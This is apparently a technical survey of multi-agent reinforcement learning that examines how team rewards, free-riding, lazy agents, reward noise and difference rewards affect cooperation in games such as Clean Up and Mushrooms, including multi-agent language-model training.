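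Other SocialJax results also fall short of what seems possible. In Clean Up, agents earned 970 with a team reward but 1,411 with a target angle of 90°. In Gift Refinement, selfish agents earned 105 with almost no gifts, which suggests that they collected about 105 tokens. If agents passed each of these on twice, they would have 105 × 9 = 945. Agents with a team reward reached 505. They could probably have done better, though 945 may be out of reach because giving takes time and an agent can hold only 15 tokens of each level.

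In Commons Harvest, a lone agent's return is an easy baseline to measure. If a whole group earns less than that under a team reward, something other than selfishness is lowering its return.

### Does sharing help in the mushroom game?

Two studies of the Mushrooms game found different effects of sharing rewards. In Guo and colleagues' study, SocialJax agents earned 398 with a team reward and 232 without one. The number of blue mushrooms they ate, the kind that gives the most to other agents, rose from 4 to 20. Willis and colleagues, who call the game Externality Mushrooms, found that returns fell slightly as agents shared more of their rewards. They concluded that their version was not a social dilemma.

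Both versions have five agents and the same rewards for the three main kinds of mushroom. A red one gives 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split among all five agents. A blue one gives 3, split among the four agents that did not eat it. The eater's immediate reward is therefore:

| Mushroom | Individual reward | Team reward (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0.2 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 |
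| Blue | 0 | 0.6 |

Red mushrooms give the highest individual reward and blue the lowest, and the team reward reverses this order. In SocialJax, an agent must also stand still to digest, for 10 steps after eating a red mushroom, 15 after a green one and 20 after a blue one. Even when the team reward is divided by digestion time, blue is still best for the group and red worst.

This game differs from an ordinary dilemma because, in the version used by Willis and colleagues, eating a mushroom causes more of the same colour to appear. An agent that chooses green over red gives up 0.6 in immediate reward but gains 0.4 from each additional green mushroom that a co-player later eats. One and a half of these would make up the loss, or about four if they came 100 steps later and the discount factor were 0.99. Willis and colleagues concluded that green is the better choice even for a purely selfish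 agent.

Selfish agents trained from scratch in the five-player game ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and ended up with low returns, although each of them would have earned more by switching to green ones. When Willis and colleagues instead added players one at a time, selfish agents did learn to eat green mushrooms. A lone agent receives the full 2 from a green mushroom, so green is clearly better than red. With two players, the immediate rewards are equal, and with three or more, red gives the larger immediate reward. By then the agents had learned to eat green mushrooms, and the extra growth made it worthwhile to continue. Willis and colleagues also mixed these agents with ones trained from scratch and found that an agent generally did better with the more cooperative policy.

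The SocialJax agents on individual reward apparently had no such preparation, so their return of 232 may reflect the same failure to discover which behaviour is most rewarding. This seems the most likely reason for the disagreement, but the games also differ. In SocialJax, eating a mushroom of any colour can make red ones grow back, eating a blue one can bring back both green and blue, and orange mushrooms reduce every agent's reward by 0.2. In the other version, orange mushrooms destroy red ones. The SocialJax version may therefore be a real dilemma while the other is not. One could test this by training SocialJax agents on individual reward while adding players one at a time, and seeing how much of the gap between 232 and 398 remains.

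### Repairing an incentive or helping agents learn

The mushroom game shows that a team reward can raise the collective return for two reasons. Cooperation may lower a selfish agent's own return, and the team reward then changes which behavior is best for the agent. Or cooperation may already raise the agent's own return, but so late or so rarely that the agent never learns to cooperate, and the team reward then makes the benefit easier to detect. Comparing final returns cannot distinguish between the two cases, because the selfish baseline is low in both.

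One way to tell these two explanations apart is to keep training agents that already cooperate, but on individual reward. If cooperation decays, the incentive was the problem, and if it lasts, the agents probably just needed help finding it. Adding players one at a time comes close to this test, because the agents enter the large group with skills they learned in a smaller one.

By this standard, the gain in Commons Harvest seems to come mostly from fixing the incentive. The selfish agents of Willis and colleagues harvested sustainably in small groups but stopped doing so as the group grew. The same is probably true of Coins, although it lacks such a test. Taking the other player's coin gives the taker a reward of 1 with no direct penalty, and the selfish players in SocialJax were evidently good at collecting coins.

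Clean Up involves both problems. In Willis and colleagues' experiments, selfish agents cleaned the river once they had been taught how, so at least part of the rise from 0 to 970 probably came from fixing a learning failure. But sharing rewards also increased the harvest of agents that already knew how to clean, so they had been cleaning less than was good for the group.

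## Why some agents stop contributing under a team reward

Training with a team reward often ends with some agents working while others do very little, even though every agent has a stake in the whole group's return. An idle agent may be free-riding, which means it does better by leaving the work to its co-players because working has a drawback for it that they don't share. It may instead be a lazy agent, which would gain from contributing but has never learned how. Other agents only look idle because they specialise in work that earns no reward directly. Changing an agent's reward can stop free-riding, but a lazy agent needs a better way to learn, and a specialist needs no correction.

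### Free-riding when agents share output but not effort

In Clean Up, agents cannot free-ride under a full team reward. An agent that cleans gives up apples it could have picked, but those apples would have counted toward the team's total, so losing them lowers every agent's reward equally. To free-ride, an agent must have something to gain or lose that isn't part of the shared reward.

Economists know this case from the workplace. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied groups whose members share what they produce while each bears the cost of its own effort. Suppose that n workers produce an output equal to their total effort, and that an effort of e costs the worker e²/2. If they split the output equally, worker i's payoff is:

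(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ)/n − eᵢ²/2

When a worker's effort is e, a small increase in effort raises output by the same amount, but the extra work is a loss to the worker of e times that amount. The group therefore gains from extra effort until e reaches 1. But each of the n workers receives only 1/n of the extra output and so stops at e = 1/n, or 0.2 in a team of five, whatever the others do.

| Workers | Effort of each | Payoff of each | Payoff of each if all chose 1 |
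|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The total output is 1 in every row, so a hundred workers who split their output produce no more than one worker alone. A conscientious worker can't fix this by working harder. If one of five workers raises its effort from 0.2 to 1 while the others stay at 0.2, its payoff falls from 0.18 to −0.14.

If the workers also pooled their effort costs, each would receive 1/n of the output minus 1/n of all the costs, and each would choose an effort of 1. A team reward that includes everything the agents care about therefore solves the problem. But a designer might pool only what is easy to measure. If delivery robots from several firms shared their revenue while each firm paid for its own electricity, each robot would do too little.

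Choosing between the sum and the mean makes no difference when agents share everything, but it matters once there is a private cost. If each of the five workers received the whole output, minus its own cost, it would choose an effort of 1. An employer couldn't offer this because it would have to pay out five times what the workers produced.

### Why no way of dividing the output works

Holmstrom's best-known result is that efficient effort can't be a Nash equilibrium under any budget-balanced rule, meaning one that pays out exactly what the team produces.

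Border's *Moral hazard in teams* gives a short argument that workers who share their team's output won't all choose the efficient effort. A worker chooses it only if their pay rises by 1 whenever output rises by 1. For all n workers to choose it, total pay would have to rise by n, but a budget-balanced rule pays out exactly what the team produces, so total pay rises by only 1. Border calls this a fake proof because it assumes that pay changes smoothly with output, whereas a rule could cut pay sharply whenever output fell below a target.

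The example of the five workers shows why a sharp cut in pay doesn't help. If all five choose an effort of 1, output is 5. A worker who drops to 0.9 saves 0.095 in effort costs, so deterring this requires cutting the worker's pay by at least 0.095. Pay depends only on total output, which can't be used to identify who slackened, so deterring all five means cutting everyone's pay by at least that much, or 0.475 in total. But a budget-balanced rule has to pay out the full output of 4.9, which is only 0.1 less than before, so at least one worker gains by slackening.

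An outsider who can keep some of the output can solve this problem. Suppose an employer pays each worker 1 if output reaches 5 and keeps everything otherwise. A worker who reduces their effort now loses their whole pay to save at most 0.5 in effort costs. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms that partly separate ownership from labour an advantage over partnerships. However, the scheme also has a bad equilibrium in which nobody works, because if the other four do nothing, a lone worker would need an effort of 5, at a cost of 12.5, to earn 1.

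The result assumes that pay can depend only on total output and that workers value money linearly. If workers are risk-averse, an efficient budget-balanced rule can exist. *How to share it out* (2017) relaxes the first assumption and derives an efficient budget-balanced rule for teams whose pay can also depend on some statistic of the members' efforts, such as a ranking. A worker who slacks off then risks losing pay to a colleague.

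A simulator usually records everything each agent does, so the free-riding Holmstrom described is mainly a danger when agents have different owners, who can hide their costs and efforts from one another.

### The lazy agent problem

Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, described how an agent can fail to contribute even when contributing doesn't disadvantage it individually. They trained pairs of agents on a single team reward. When one central learner controlled both, it could end up with one active agent and one that did almost nothing. They suggest that once one agent has learned something useful, the other's exploration interferes with it and lowers the team reward, so the second agent learns to stay inactive.

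A football team of two illustrates why an agent may stop contributing under a team reward (see Hausknecht's 2016 doctoral thesis). Suppose the better player scores with 30% of its shots, the weaker one scores with 10%, and 80% of passes arrive. When the weaker player has the ball, shooting leads to a goal 10% of the time and passing 24% of the time. It therefore learns to pass and never gets the practice that might have raised its own scoring rate to 30%, which is better than passing.

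The weaker player has no conflict of interest with its teammate, because more goals would raise its own reward too. Doubling the reward for a goal wouldn't help, because it would also double the value of passing. Agents in Claus and Boutilier's climbing game similarly avoid the best action, but they do so because their partners aren't ready for it, whereas here the agent itself isn't ready.

Sunehag and colleagues also found a lazy agent in Fetch, a grid game in which two agents collect items on one side of a map and carry them back to the other. The team earns 3 for each pick-up and 5 for each delivery. On the hardest map, a single narrow corridor connects the two sides, so an agent still wandering around can easily block a teammate that has learned the route. Sunehag and colleagues proposed value decomposition as a remedy, but it still left one agent lazy on this map when the agents had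 separate networks.

The agents could learn the task when they shared parameters, which makes it harder for just one agent to become idle. Sunehag and colleagues also gave each copy of the network a label for its role, so the two could still behave differently where the task required it. With these labels, the agents learned the corridor task perfectly.

Other researchers explain laziness more simply, as the result of rewarding agents for their teammates' work. Ayvaz, Cheng and Hao (2023), in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a common reward lets badly behaving agents benefit from the good behaviour of others. But unearned reward alone doesn't teach an agent to be idle. If the average reward is the same whether the agent works or not, the policy gradient doesn't push it either way on average, although the learning signal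 becomes noisier. An agent learns to do nothing only if trying lowers the average reward, as it does for the clumsy footballer.

### Specialists and spare agents

An agent's own earnings can be a misleading measure of its contribution. In Clean Up, Willis and colleagues recorded an agent that cleaned part of the time before the group shared rewards and full-time afterwards. Once it stopped picking apples, its individual reward was zero, the lowest possible, yet its co-players' harvest depended on a clean river. The recording covers one training run, so it shows that this division of labour can emerge but not how often.

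Under individual reward, this role would pay nothing. A full team reward pays the cleaner as much as the agents that do the picking.

Sunehag and colleagues designed a game, Checkers, in which a player can lower the team's reward by doing its job. One player earns the team 10 points for each apple and loses it 10 for each lemon, while the other earns or loses 1. A wall of lemons stands between the players and the apples. The second player should eat lemons to clear a path and leave the apples to its teammate. One lemon and one apple then earn the team −1 + 10 = 9 points, compared with −10 + 1 = −9 if the players swapped jobs.

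Sometimes a team has more agents than it needs, as in Commons Harvest, where seven agents collected less than one did alone. An agent there would have been right to stand idle.

### What happens when an agent is missing

One way to test an idle agent is to run the trained team without it and measure how much the collective return changes:

| Why the agent does little | Effect of removing it | Effect of making it do more of the usual work |
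|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Small loss | The team gains but the agent loses |
| Laziness | Small loss, or a gain | Both gain, but only after the agent has practised |
| Specialisation | Large loss | The team loses the specialist's work |
| Too many agents | No loss, or a gain | No gain |

Removing an agent from the team shows whether it is a specialist, but not whether it is lazy or a free-rider. To tell those two apart, one can teach the agent the missing skill and then continue training it on the same reward. A lazy agent should keep contributing, whereas a free-rider should stop again.

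The test can also give misleading results when agents can replace one another. If either of two cleaners can keep the river clean, removing one does not reduce the number of apples the team collects, although removing both would leave the team with none. A researcher can freeze the agent instead of removing it, but the results may differ. In the Fetch corridor, a frozen agent could block its teammate, while a missing one would not.

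Ayvaz and colleagues built the removal of agents into training. They trained simulated cars to provoke an autonomous vehicle into crashing, to expose the vehicle's faults. A car earns a reward when the front of the autonomous vehicle hits it and a penalty when it collides with another simulated car. The team reward is the sum over all the cars. Removing a car far from the accident would not change the outcome, so that car deserves no credit.

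During training, Ayvaz and colleagues estimate how much reward the other cars would have received if one car were deleted. Simulating the rest of the episode after every deletion would take too long, so they train a second network to predict the result. They report that this method generated crashes more effectively than either individual or team reward.

### Testing whether an agent caused the reward

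In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) tried to detect laziness without removing any agents. They tested whether each agent's observations helped to cause the team reward, and withheld the reward from agents whose observations didn't. The agents had separate networks and played four games. In Predator-Prey, four agents chase two prey, and each capture needs at least two agents. In Lumberjacks, felling a tree takes one to four agents. The other two games are StarCraft battles, three against three and five against five.

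Pina and colleagues began with hand-written rules. In Predator-Prey, an agent receives the reward for a capture only if a prey was in its view just before. In StarCraft, an agent receives the reward for damage only if an enemy was within its sight range, but every agent receives the reward for winning. Over six training runs per game, agents trained with these rules did better than independent learners trained on the plain team reward. The difference was small in Predator-Prey and large in Lumberjacks, where the independent learners did not reach a good reward. QMIX, a method that uses information about the whole group during training, learned Lumberjacks faster, but the agents trained with rules eventually matched it.

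Next, they trained a network to make the same judgement by looking for Granger causality. One series of measurements Granger-causes another if its past values improve predictions of the other. Each successful episode supplied a series of observations for every agent and a series of team rewards. Pina and colleagues then compared the network's answers with those of their own rules:

| Game | Agrees with the rules | Credits an agent that the rules don't | Denies credit that the rules give |
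|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Lumberjacks | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| StarCraft, three against three | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| StarCraft, five against five | 87% | 12% | 1% |

They consider undeserved credit a mild error, because the agent then learns from the team reward as usual. But a network that credited every agent would make only this kind of error, so the accuracy figures are hard to judge without knowing how many agents the rules credited. Granger causality also concerns prediction, and the observations of an idle agent with a good view of the hunt may predict the capture well.

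Pina and colleagues tested the network's effect on training in versions of the games with fewer rewards. When five StarCraft agents faced a single enemy, only two of the plain learners fired, while the other three wandered around. All five agents trained with the network's judgements fired. Pina and colleagues treat this as a cure for laziness, but acknowledge that a team may not need all its agents in these easier games. They argue that training everyone is still worthwhile because the skills would be useful if the team later faced a harder task.

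Rules based on what an agent can see would work badly in Clean Up. A full-time cleaner may have no apple in view when its co-players eat, so a rule like the one for Predator-Prey would withhold its reward for the cleaning that made the apples grow.

### Lazy agents among language models

The problem also arises when language models train together. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents solve mathematics problems by taking turns. A planner breaks the problem into steps, and a solver carries them out. Both are the same language model with different instructions, and they share one reward based on whether the final answer is correct.

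Zhang and colleagues measured each turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn and checking how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had considerable influence. During training, the solver's influence rose slightly, then dropped almost to zero, and the planner took over. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after.

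One example problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, so it calculated 2,520 instead of the correct 1,260. The solver returned a blank turn and then repeated the planner's number. After Zhang and colleagues changed the training method, the planner asked which letters repeat, and the solver found both pairs.

They trace the laziness to how the training algorithm weights turns. The algorithm, a version of GRPO, generates several attempts at each question and reinforces those that do better than the group's average. To avoid favouring long conversations, it divides each attempt's update by the number of turns. Each turn therefore gets a weight of 1/2 in a successful two-turn attempt but only 1/4 in an equally successful four-turn one. Early in training, conversations with blank or copied turns were shorter, so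 their turns received stronger reinforcement.

This explanation seems incomplete. Zhang and colleagues write that short attempts also receive a milder penalty when they fail, but under their formula the penalty is larger, because it too is divided by fewer turns. If lazy conversations succeeded as often as the others, the larger rewards and penalties would cancel on average. The division probably strengthens laziness only where short conversations already succeed more often. They may well do so early on, since extra turns give a weak model more chances to go wrong. That would resemble the case Sunehag and colleagues described, in which a second agent's early efforts lower the team's reward.

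Sharing a network prevented this problem in Fetch but not in this pair, probably because the different instructions let one model behave in two ways. Telling the solver never to give trivial replies, and the planner to leave the final calculation to the solver, raised MATH500 accuracy only to 75.6%. Scoring each turn with a separate reward model was worse, and training collapsed after about 30 steps.

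The remedy that worked has three parts. Zhang and colleagues removed the division by the number of turns and added a bonus for turns that influence what follows. They also let the solver discard its earlier work and start again, with a reward when this made a correct answer more likely. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size (parameters) | One agent, trained alone | Planner and solver, untrained | Planner and solver, trained with ReMA | Planner and solver, with the remedy |
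|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 30.6 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
| 7 billion | 55.1 | 50.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| 14 billion | 58.1 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 62.5 |

Two trained agents did worse than one at every size without the remedy, but 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points better with it. The comparison may somewhat overstate the remedy's benefit, because the models that used it were first trained on worked examples of restarting, which Zhang and colleagues prepared with GPT-4o.

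Training the 7-billion-parameter model with one part missing at a time showed how much each part mattered. Accuracy on Olympiad Bench fell from 52.3% to 47.9% with the division by turns restored, to 45.3% without the influence bonus, and to 50.6% without restarts. The bonus therefore contributed at least as much as correcting the formula, which again suggests that the formula was only part of the cause.

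Rewarding influence can give a solver little credit for a useful check, because checking the plan and finding no mistake may barely change what the planner writes next.

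## Why a team reward tells each agent less as agents are added

Under a team reward, an agent's reward also depends on its co-players' good luck and mistakes. These effects average out over many episodes, so they don't bias what the agent learns about its own actions. But they make each episode a less reliable guide to how good those actions were, and each additional co-player makes it less reliable still.

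### A simple model

In an illustrative model, each of n agents repeatedly chooses between two actions, and the better one raises the agent's individual reward by δ on average. An agent's action affects only its own reward. Individual rewards also vary randomly with variance σ², independently of one another.

Suppose an agent tries each action m times and compares the average rewards. Under individual reward, the expected difference is δ, with a standard error of √(2σ²/m). If the agent receives the sum of all the rewards instead, the expected difference is still δ, because its choice doesn't affect the other n − 1 rewards. Those rewards keep varying, though. They add (n − 1)σ² to the variance, which brings it to nσ². For the difference to reach two standard errors, the number of times the agent has to try each action is:

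m = 8nσ²/δ²

With δ = 1 and σ² = 4, that is 32 times for an agent learning alone, 224 in a team of seven and 3,200 in a team of a hundred. The agents can all experiment in the same episodes, so the team needs n times as many episodes as a lone learner.

Averaging the rewards instead of adding them doesn't reduce the number of samples an agent needs, because dividing the sum by n shrinks the agent's effect and the random variation by the same factor. With seven agents, the mean reward varies less than any single reward, but the agent's own effect on it is only δ/7.

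### What partial sharing saves and costs

With a sharing ratio of w, an agent trains on its own reward plus w times each co-player's reward, so the co-players add w²(n − 1)σ² to the variance. Because w is squared, halving it removes three quarters of this added variance. For seven agents, the added variance is 6σ² under a full team reward (w = 1) and 1.5σ² at w = 0.5.

The drawback is that the agent's effect on its co-players also shrinks by a factor of w, and this effect is the reason for sharing rewards in the first place. Suppose that cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives each of its six co-players 0.5. Cooperation then changes the agent's training reward by 3w − 1. The table compares learning to cooperate with learning a private skill that is worth 1 to the agent and nothing to anyone else. The sample counts are multiples of what the private skill takes under individual reward:

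| Sharing ratio w | Variance added by co-players | Samples to learn the private skill | Samples to learn to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Agent learns to defect |
| 0.25 | 0.4σ² | 1.4 | Agent learns to defect |
| 0.5 | 1.5σ² | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3.4σ² | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 6σ² | 7 | 1.8 |

With partial sharing, agents learn the private skill faster but learn to cooperate more slowly. At w = 0.5 the training reward is much less noisy than at w = 1, but cooperation is worth only 0.5 instead of 2, and the smaller benefit slows learning more than the lower noise speeds it up. In this model, raising w between 0 and 1 always reduces the number of samples needed to learn an act that lowers the agent's own reward but benefits the group.

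In Clean Up, agents must learn both to clean the river and to pick apples. Guo and colleagues' agents earned more in this game when they shared only part of their reward, perhaps partly because the reward signal for apple-picking was less noisy.

### Filtering out the co-players

Chang, Ho and Kaelbling (2003), in *All learning is local*, treat the co-players' contribution as noise that an agent can estimate and subtract. Their agent assumes that the global reward at step t has two parts:

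gₜ = r(i) + bₜ

Here r(i) is a fixed reward for being in state i, and bₜ is the part of the global reward that comes from other agents. The agent also assumes that b follows a random walk, changing at each step by a random amount that averages zero. If the agent returns to a state and the global reward is 30 higher than last time, b has probably risen by about 30. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, uses many such comparisons to estimate b and every r(i). The agent then learns from its estimate of r(i) instead of the global reward.

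In their main test, ten agents moved around separate copies of a 25-cell grid where one cell gave a reward of 20 and another gave 10. The agents couldn't interfere with one another, but each received the sum of all ten rewards. Most of the filtering agents quickly found the best policy. Three learned a slightly worse one, which Chang and colleagues attribute mainly to how much the agents explored.

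About half of the agents that learned directly from the global reward found the best policy early. When the rest began to find it too, the global reward rose, and the early learners' performance dropped sharply. They had "unlearned" their good behaviour, probably because the values they had estimated at different times were no longer comparable. The simple model leaves this problem out because its co-players only add random variation around a fixed average, whereas real co-players improve, so the average moves. Chang and colleagues note that agents learning from the global reward would settle on the best policy only if they all reached it at the same time, which becomes less likely in larger groups.

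The filter also did better than plain learning in a test with eight mobile relays in a radio network, where the agents did affect one another. But it would be risky in a social dilemma. If an agent strips a patch of apples and its co-players find none there 100 steps later, the filter will probably treat their loss as part of b and remove it, leaving the agent with something close to individual reward.

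### How much one number can convey

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, show that the difficulty remains even when nothing is random. In their example, each of n agents chooses once between two actions. For each agent, one action always earns a reward of 1 and the other always earns 0, but the agents don't know which is which. If each agent receives its own reward, it can identify the correct action after a single trial, whatever the size of the group. If the learning algorithm receives only the mean reward across agents, it can calculate how many chose correctly but not which ones.

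The proof counts possibilities. The mean can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and the algorithm can choose among at most that many policies. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of correct actions. To come within 0.05 of the best mean reward in every such game, an algorithm therefore needs at least this many trials:

m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

The formula gives at least 22 trials for 400 agents. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, it gives about 2,800 days, although Bagnell and Ng give a rougher figure on the order of 100,000 days. The limit applies to every algorithm that learns only from the global reward, but it describes the worst case. It doesn't constrain small teams, because the formula gives less than one trial for seven agents.

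Their second result is more encouraging. If the algorithm sees every agent's individual reward, the number of trials only has to grow with the logarithm of n. This requires that each agent's state depends directly on only a limited number of neighbours, that the algorithm knows who they are, and that the agents explore every local situation often enough. The algorithm uses the individual rewards to build a model of the whole system and then picks the policy with the highest *total* reward in that model. It is therefore still working toward the team's goal, and uses the individual rewards only as more detailed data. (Finding the best policy in the model may take a great deal of computation.)

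Bagnell and Ng also used policy gradient to train agents to keep a ring of computers running, where a computer is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. With a global reward, the number of samples needed to learn rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents. With rewards from each agent's own neighbourhood, it stayed about the same, even with more than 100 agents. They point out that learning from local rewards isn't guaranteed to find the cooperative optimum, which is the risk in a social dilemma.

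### The variance of policy gradients

In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) studied the noise in the updates of agents that share a reward. They compared a joint critic, which evaluates the combination of actions that all the agents took, with an own-action critic, which evaluates only the agent's own action and averages over what its co-players might have done. If a co-player's random choice is worth either 0 or 10 to the team, with equal probability, the joint critic includes whichever value occurred, while the own-action critic always includes the average, 5.

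Both critics lead to the same update on average, but the joint critic's updates vary more. Kuba and colleagues prove that the extra variance is at most:

(n − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

Here ε is the most that any one agent's action can change the expected return, compared with that agent's average action. B limits how strongly a single action can change the agent's policy, and γ is the discount factor. The result assumes that both critics are exact. It is an upper limit, so the extra variance grows at most in proportion to the number of co-players and may grow more slowly. Subtracting a baseline that accounts for the co-players' actions, one of several ways to estimate an agent's own contribution, removes n from the limit.

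Yang and Liu (2026) measured this growth in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their one-step game, each agent assigns a unit of demand to one of several resources, and all agents share a cost that rises with congestion. The variance of an agent's policy gradient was 8.9 with five agents and about 5,700 with 1,500 agents. That is a 640-fold increase for 300 times as many agents, somewhat steeper than the simple model predicts. This may be because the shared cost is quadratic, so agents crowding the same resource increase it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

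### Experiments with more agents

Yang and Liu also trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers, with one server per agent. They compared two versions of PPO with their own method, which gives each agent an added signal based on an engineering model of a well-run system. All three performed about equally with two agents. With five, their method scored −11.0, while the PPO versions scored −21.6 and −23.0. With ten, their method scored −9.7, while the PPO versions scored −29.4 and −28.7 despite training for 2.5 times as long.

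They report that neither PPO version converged in the much larger systems, whereas their method still worked with 1,500 agents. Size alone doesn't seem to make the problem harder, because a simple rule applied by a central dispatcher scored −12.2 with ten agents and −10.7 with 1,500. But the engineering model gives the agents expert knowledge as well as a less noisy signal, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap comes from noise.

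Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, isolate the effect of noise more cleanly. In their system, several copies of a small language model each answer the same mathematics problem, a router picks one answer, and all the agents receive the mark for that answer. They compared this shared reward with a signal that subtracts an estimate of the mark the team would have received without the agent. The two signals lead to the same update on average and differ only in noise. Before training, the noise of the second signal, as a fraction of the shared reward's, was:

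| Agents | Noise relative to shared reward |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.15 |
| 9 | 0.09 |

Each agent here has less influence on the shared reward as the team grows. If the router picks at random, an agent in a team of nine determines the mark only one time in nine. The reward itself does not vary more in larger teams, because it is always one mark for one answer. By the logic of the simple model, the number of samples needed would grow with n², since the agent's effect shrinks to δ/n while the random variation stays the same.

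With three agents, Ben-Gal and Tong found no benefit from training on a related signal that was also less noisy than the shared reward. Over seven training runs, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points with this signal and by 4.6 with the shared reward, too small a difference to mean much. The shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as this signal. With nine agents, copies trained on the signal in the table beat copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of the 10 copies trained on the shared reward ended up clearly worse than before training, while none of the others did.

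This suggests noise matters little in a team of three and a lot in a team of nine. But the two experiments differed in other ways, including the exact signal and how the router chose. The agents also never saw one another's answers, so the result may not apply to agents that must coordinate.

Results from other small teams are mixed. *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on drones that hunt for other drones, compares a global reward with one that isolates each drone's contribution. The isolated reward did better with two drones, and its lead was larger with four. In *s³* (2026), however, teams of four agents that could exchange messages searched for an exit about equally well under shared and individual reward. In a second task, each agent held a number that its teammates needed. Individual reward ruined performance there, because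 sending the number helped only the others and agents learned to stay silent. The noise that three teammates add to a shared reward did no visible harm in either task.

A larger task can cause the same problem as a larger team. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) reports that drones with a shared reward failed to learn on large grids, while drones with individual rewards kept performing well. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020), in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing*, trained routers on three increasingly complex networks, with ten runs per reward on each network. When every router's reward depended on the busiest link anywhere in the network, 3, 3 and 1 runs converged. When it depended only on the router's own links, 5, 4 and 3 converged, and when the two rewards were added together,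 6, 5 and 5 did. The differences are small, and Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. Neither study tested team size separately from task difficulty.

### Where the simple model fails

The model assumes that individual rewards vary independently. If each pair of rewards has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is:

nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Shared luck, such as a good season for apples, makes ρ positive. With seven agents and ρ = 0.2, the variance of the team reward is 15.4σ², compared with 7σ² when ρ = 0. Competition makes ρ negative. If seven agents always divide the same number of apples, the team reward has no noise because the total is fixed, even though individual rewards vary. For seven agents, the team reward is less noisy than an individual reward whenever ρ is below −1/7.

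The model also assumes that an action has the same total effect in a group of any size. This is reasonable for a cleaner whose work produces a fixed number of extra apples, however many agents share them. But some actions benefit each co-player by the same amount regardless of group size, as when one agent switches on a light for everybody. The effect on the team reward then grows in proportion to the number of co-players, while the standard deviation of the noise grows only with √n, so the action becomes easier to learn in a larger group.

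Parameter sharing also changes the number of episodes needed, because each update combines the learning signals of all the agents, as *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. If all n agents need the same skill, the combined signal is n times as strong as one agent's. Under a team reward, the standard deviation of the noise also grows n-fold, so seven agents need about as many episodes as one. Under individual reward, it grows only by √n, so seven agents need about a seventh as many. Sharing therefore stops the number of episodes from growing with the team, but seven agents still need about seven times as many under a team reward as under individual reward.

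This should make a shared network learn much faster than separate ones under a team reward, but Guo and colleagues saw no such difference in SocialJax. Noise may not be the main obstacle for seven agents in these games, especially in a simulator that can average over many episodes at once.

More agents can even make exploration easier. Du and colleagues mention an argument that a growing population can push agents out of habits they would otherwise stay stuck in.

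Finally, the model has no critic. In actor-critic methods, only the variation that the critic fails to predict counts as noise. If it predicts half of the variance that six co-players add, their contribution falls from 6σ² to 3σ². Ben-Gal and Tong prove that subtracting a prediction doesn't change the average update as long as the prediction ignores the agent's own output. But even the best such prediction leaves some noise, and a poor one leaves more. A critic must also learn from the same noisy team reward, so in a large team it may take a long time to become accurate enough to help.

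## Estimating each agent's contribution to a team reward

A designer can make a team reward less noisy without going back to selfish agents. The goal remains the collective return, but each agent learns from an estimate of what its own actions added to it. The best-known ways to estimate this date from between the late 1990s and 2018, and newer methods mostly build on them.

### Difference rewards

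The oldest of these methods compares what the team earned with what it would have earned if one agent had acted differently. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, describe a reward of this form:

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

G(a) is the team reward for all the agents' actions. G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ) is what the team would have earned if agent i had taken a fixed default action cᵢ, such as standing still, and the other agents had acted as they did. Researchers now call Dᵢ a difference reward. Ben-Gal and Tong tested an estimate of it as the less noisy signal for teams of language models.

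The subtracted term doesn't depend on agent i's choice, so an action that raises Dᵢ raises the team reward by the same amount, and the agent has the same preferences as under a team reward. But much of the random variation in the co-players' rewards appears in both terms and cancels. If each agent's action affects only its own reward, everything the co-players earn cancels, and an agent in a team of seven can learn as quickly as an agent alone.

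In the three-agent cleaning game, the team earns 0, −1, 0.4 and 1.8 with zero, one, two and three cleaners. If the default is to stay idle, the rewards are:

| Co-players who clean | Team reward: clean | Team reward: stay idle | Difference reward: clean | Difference reward: stay idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0 |

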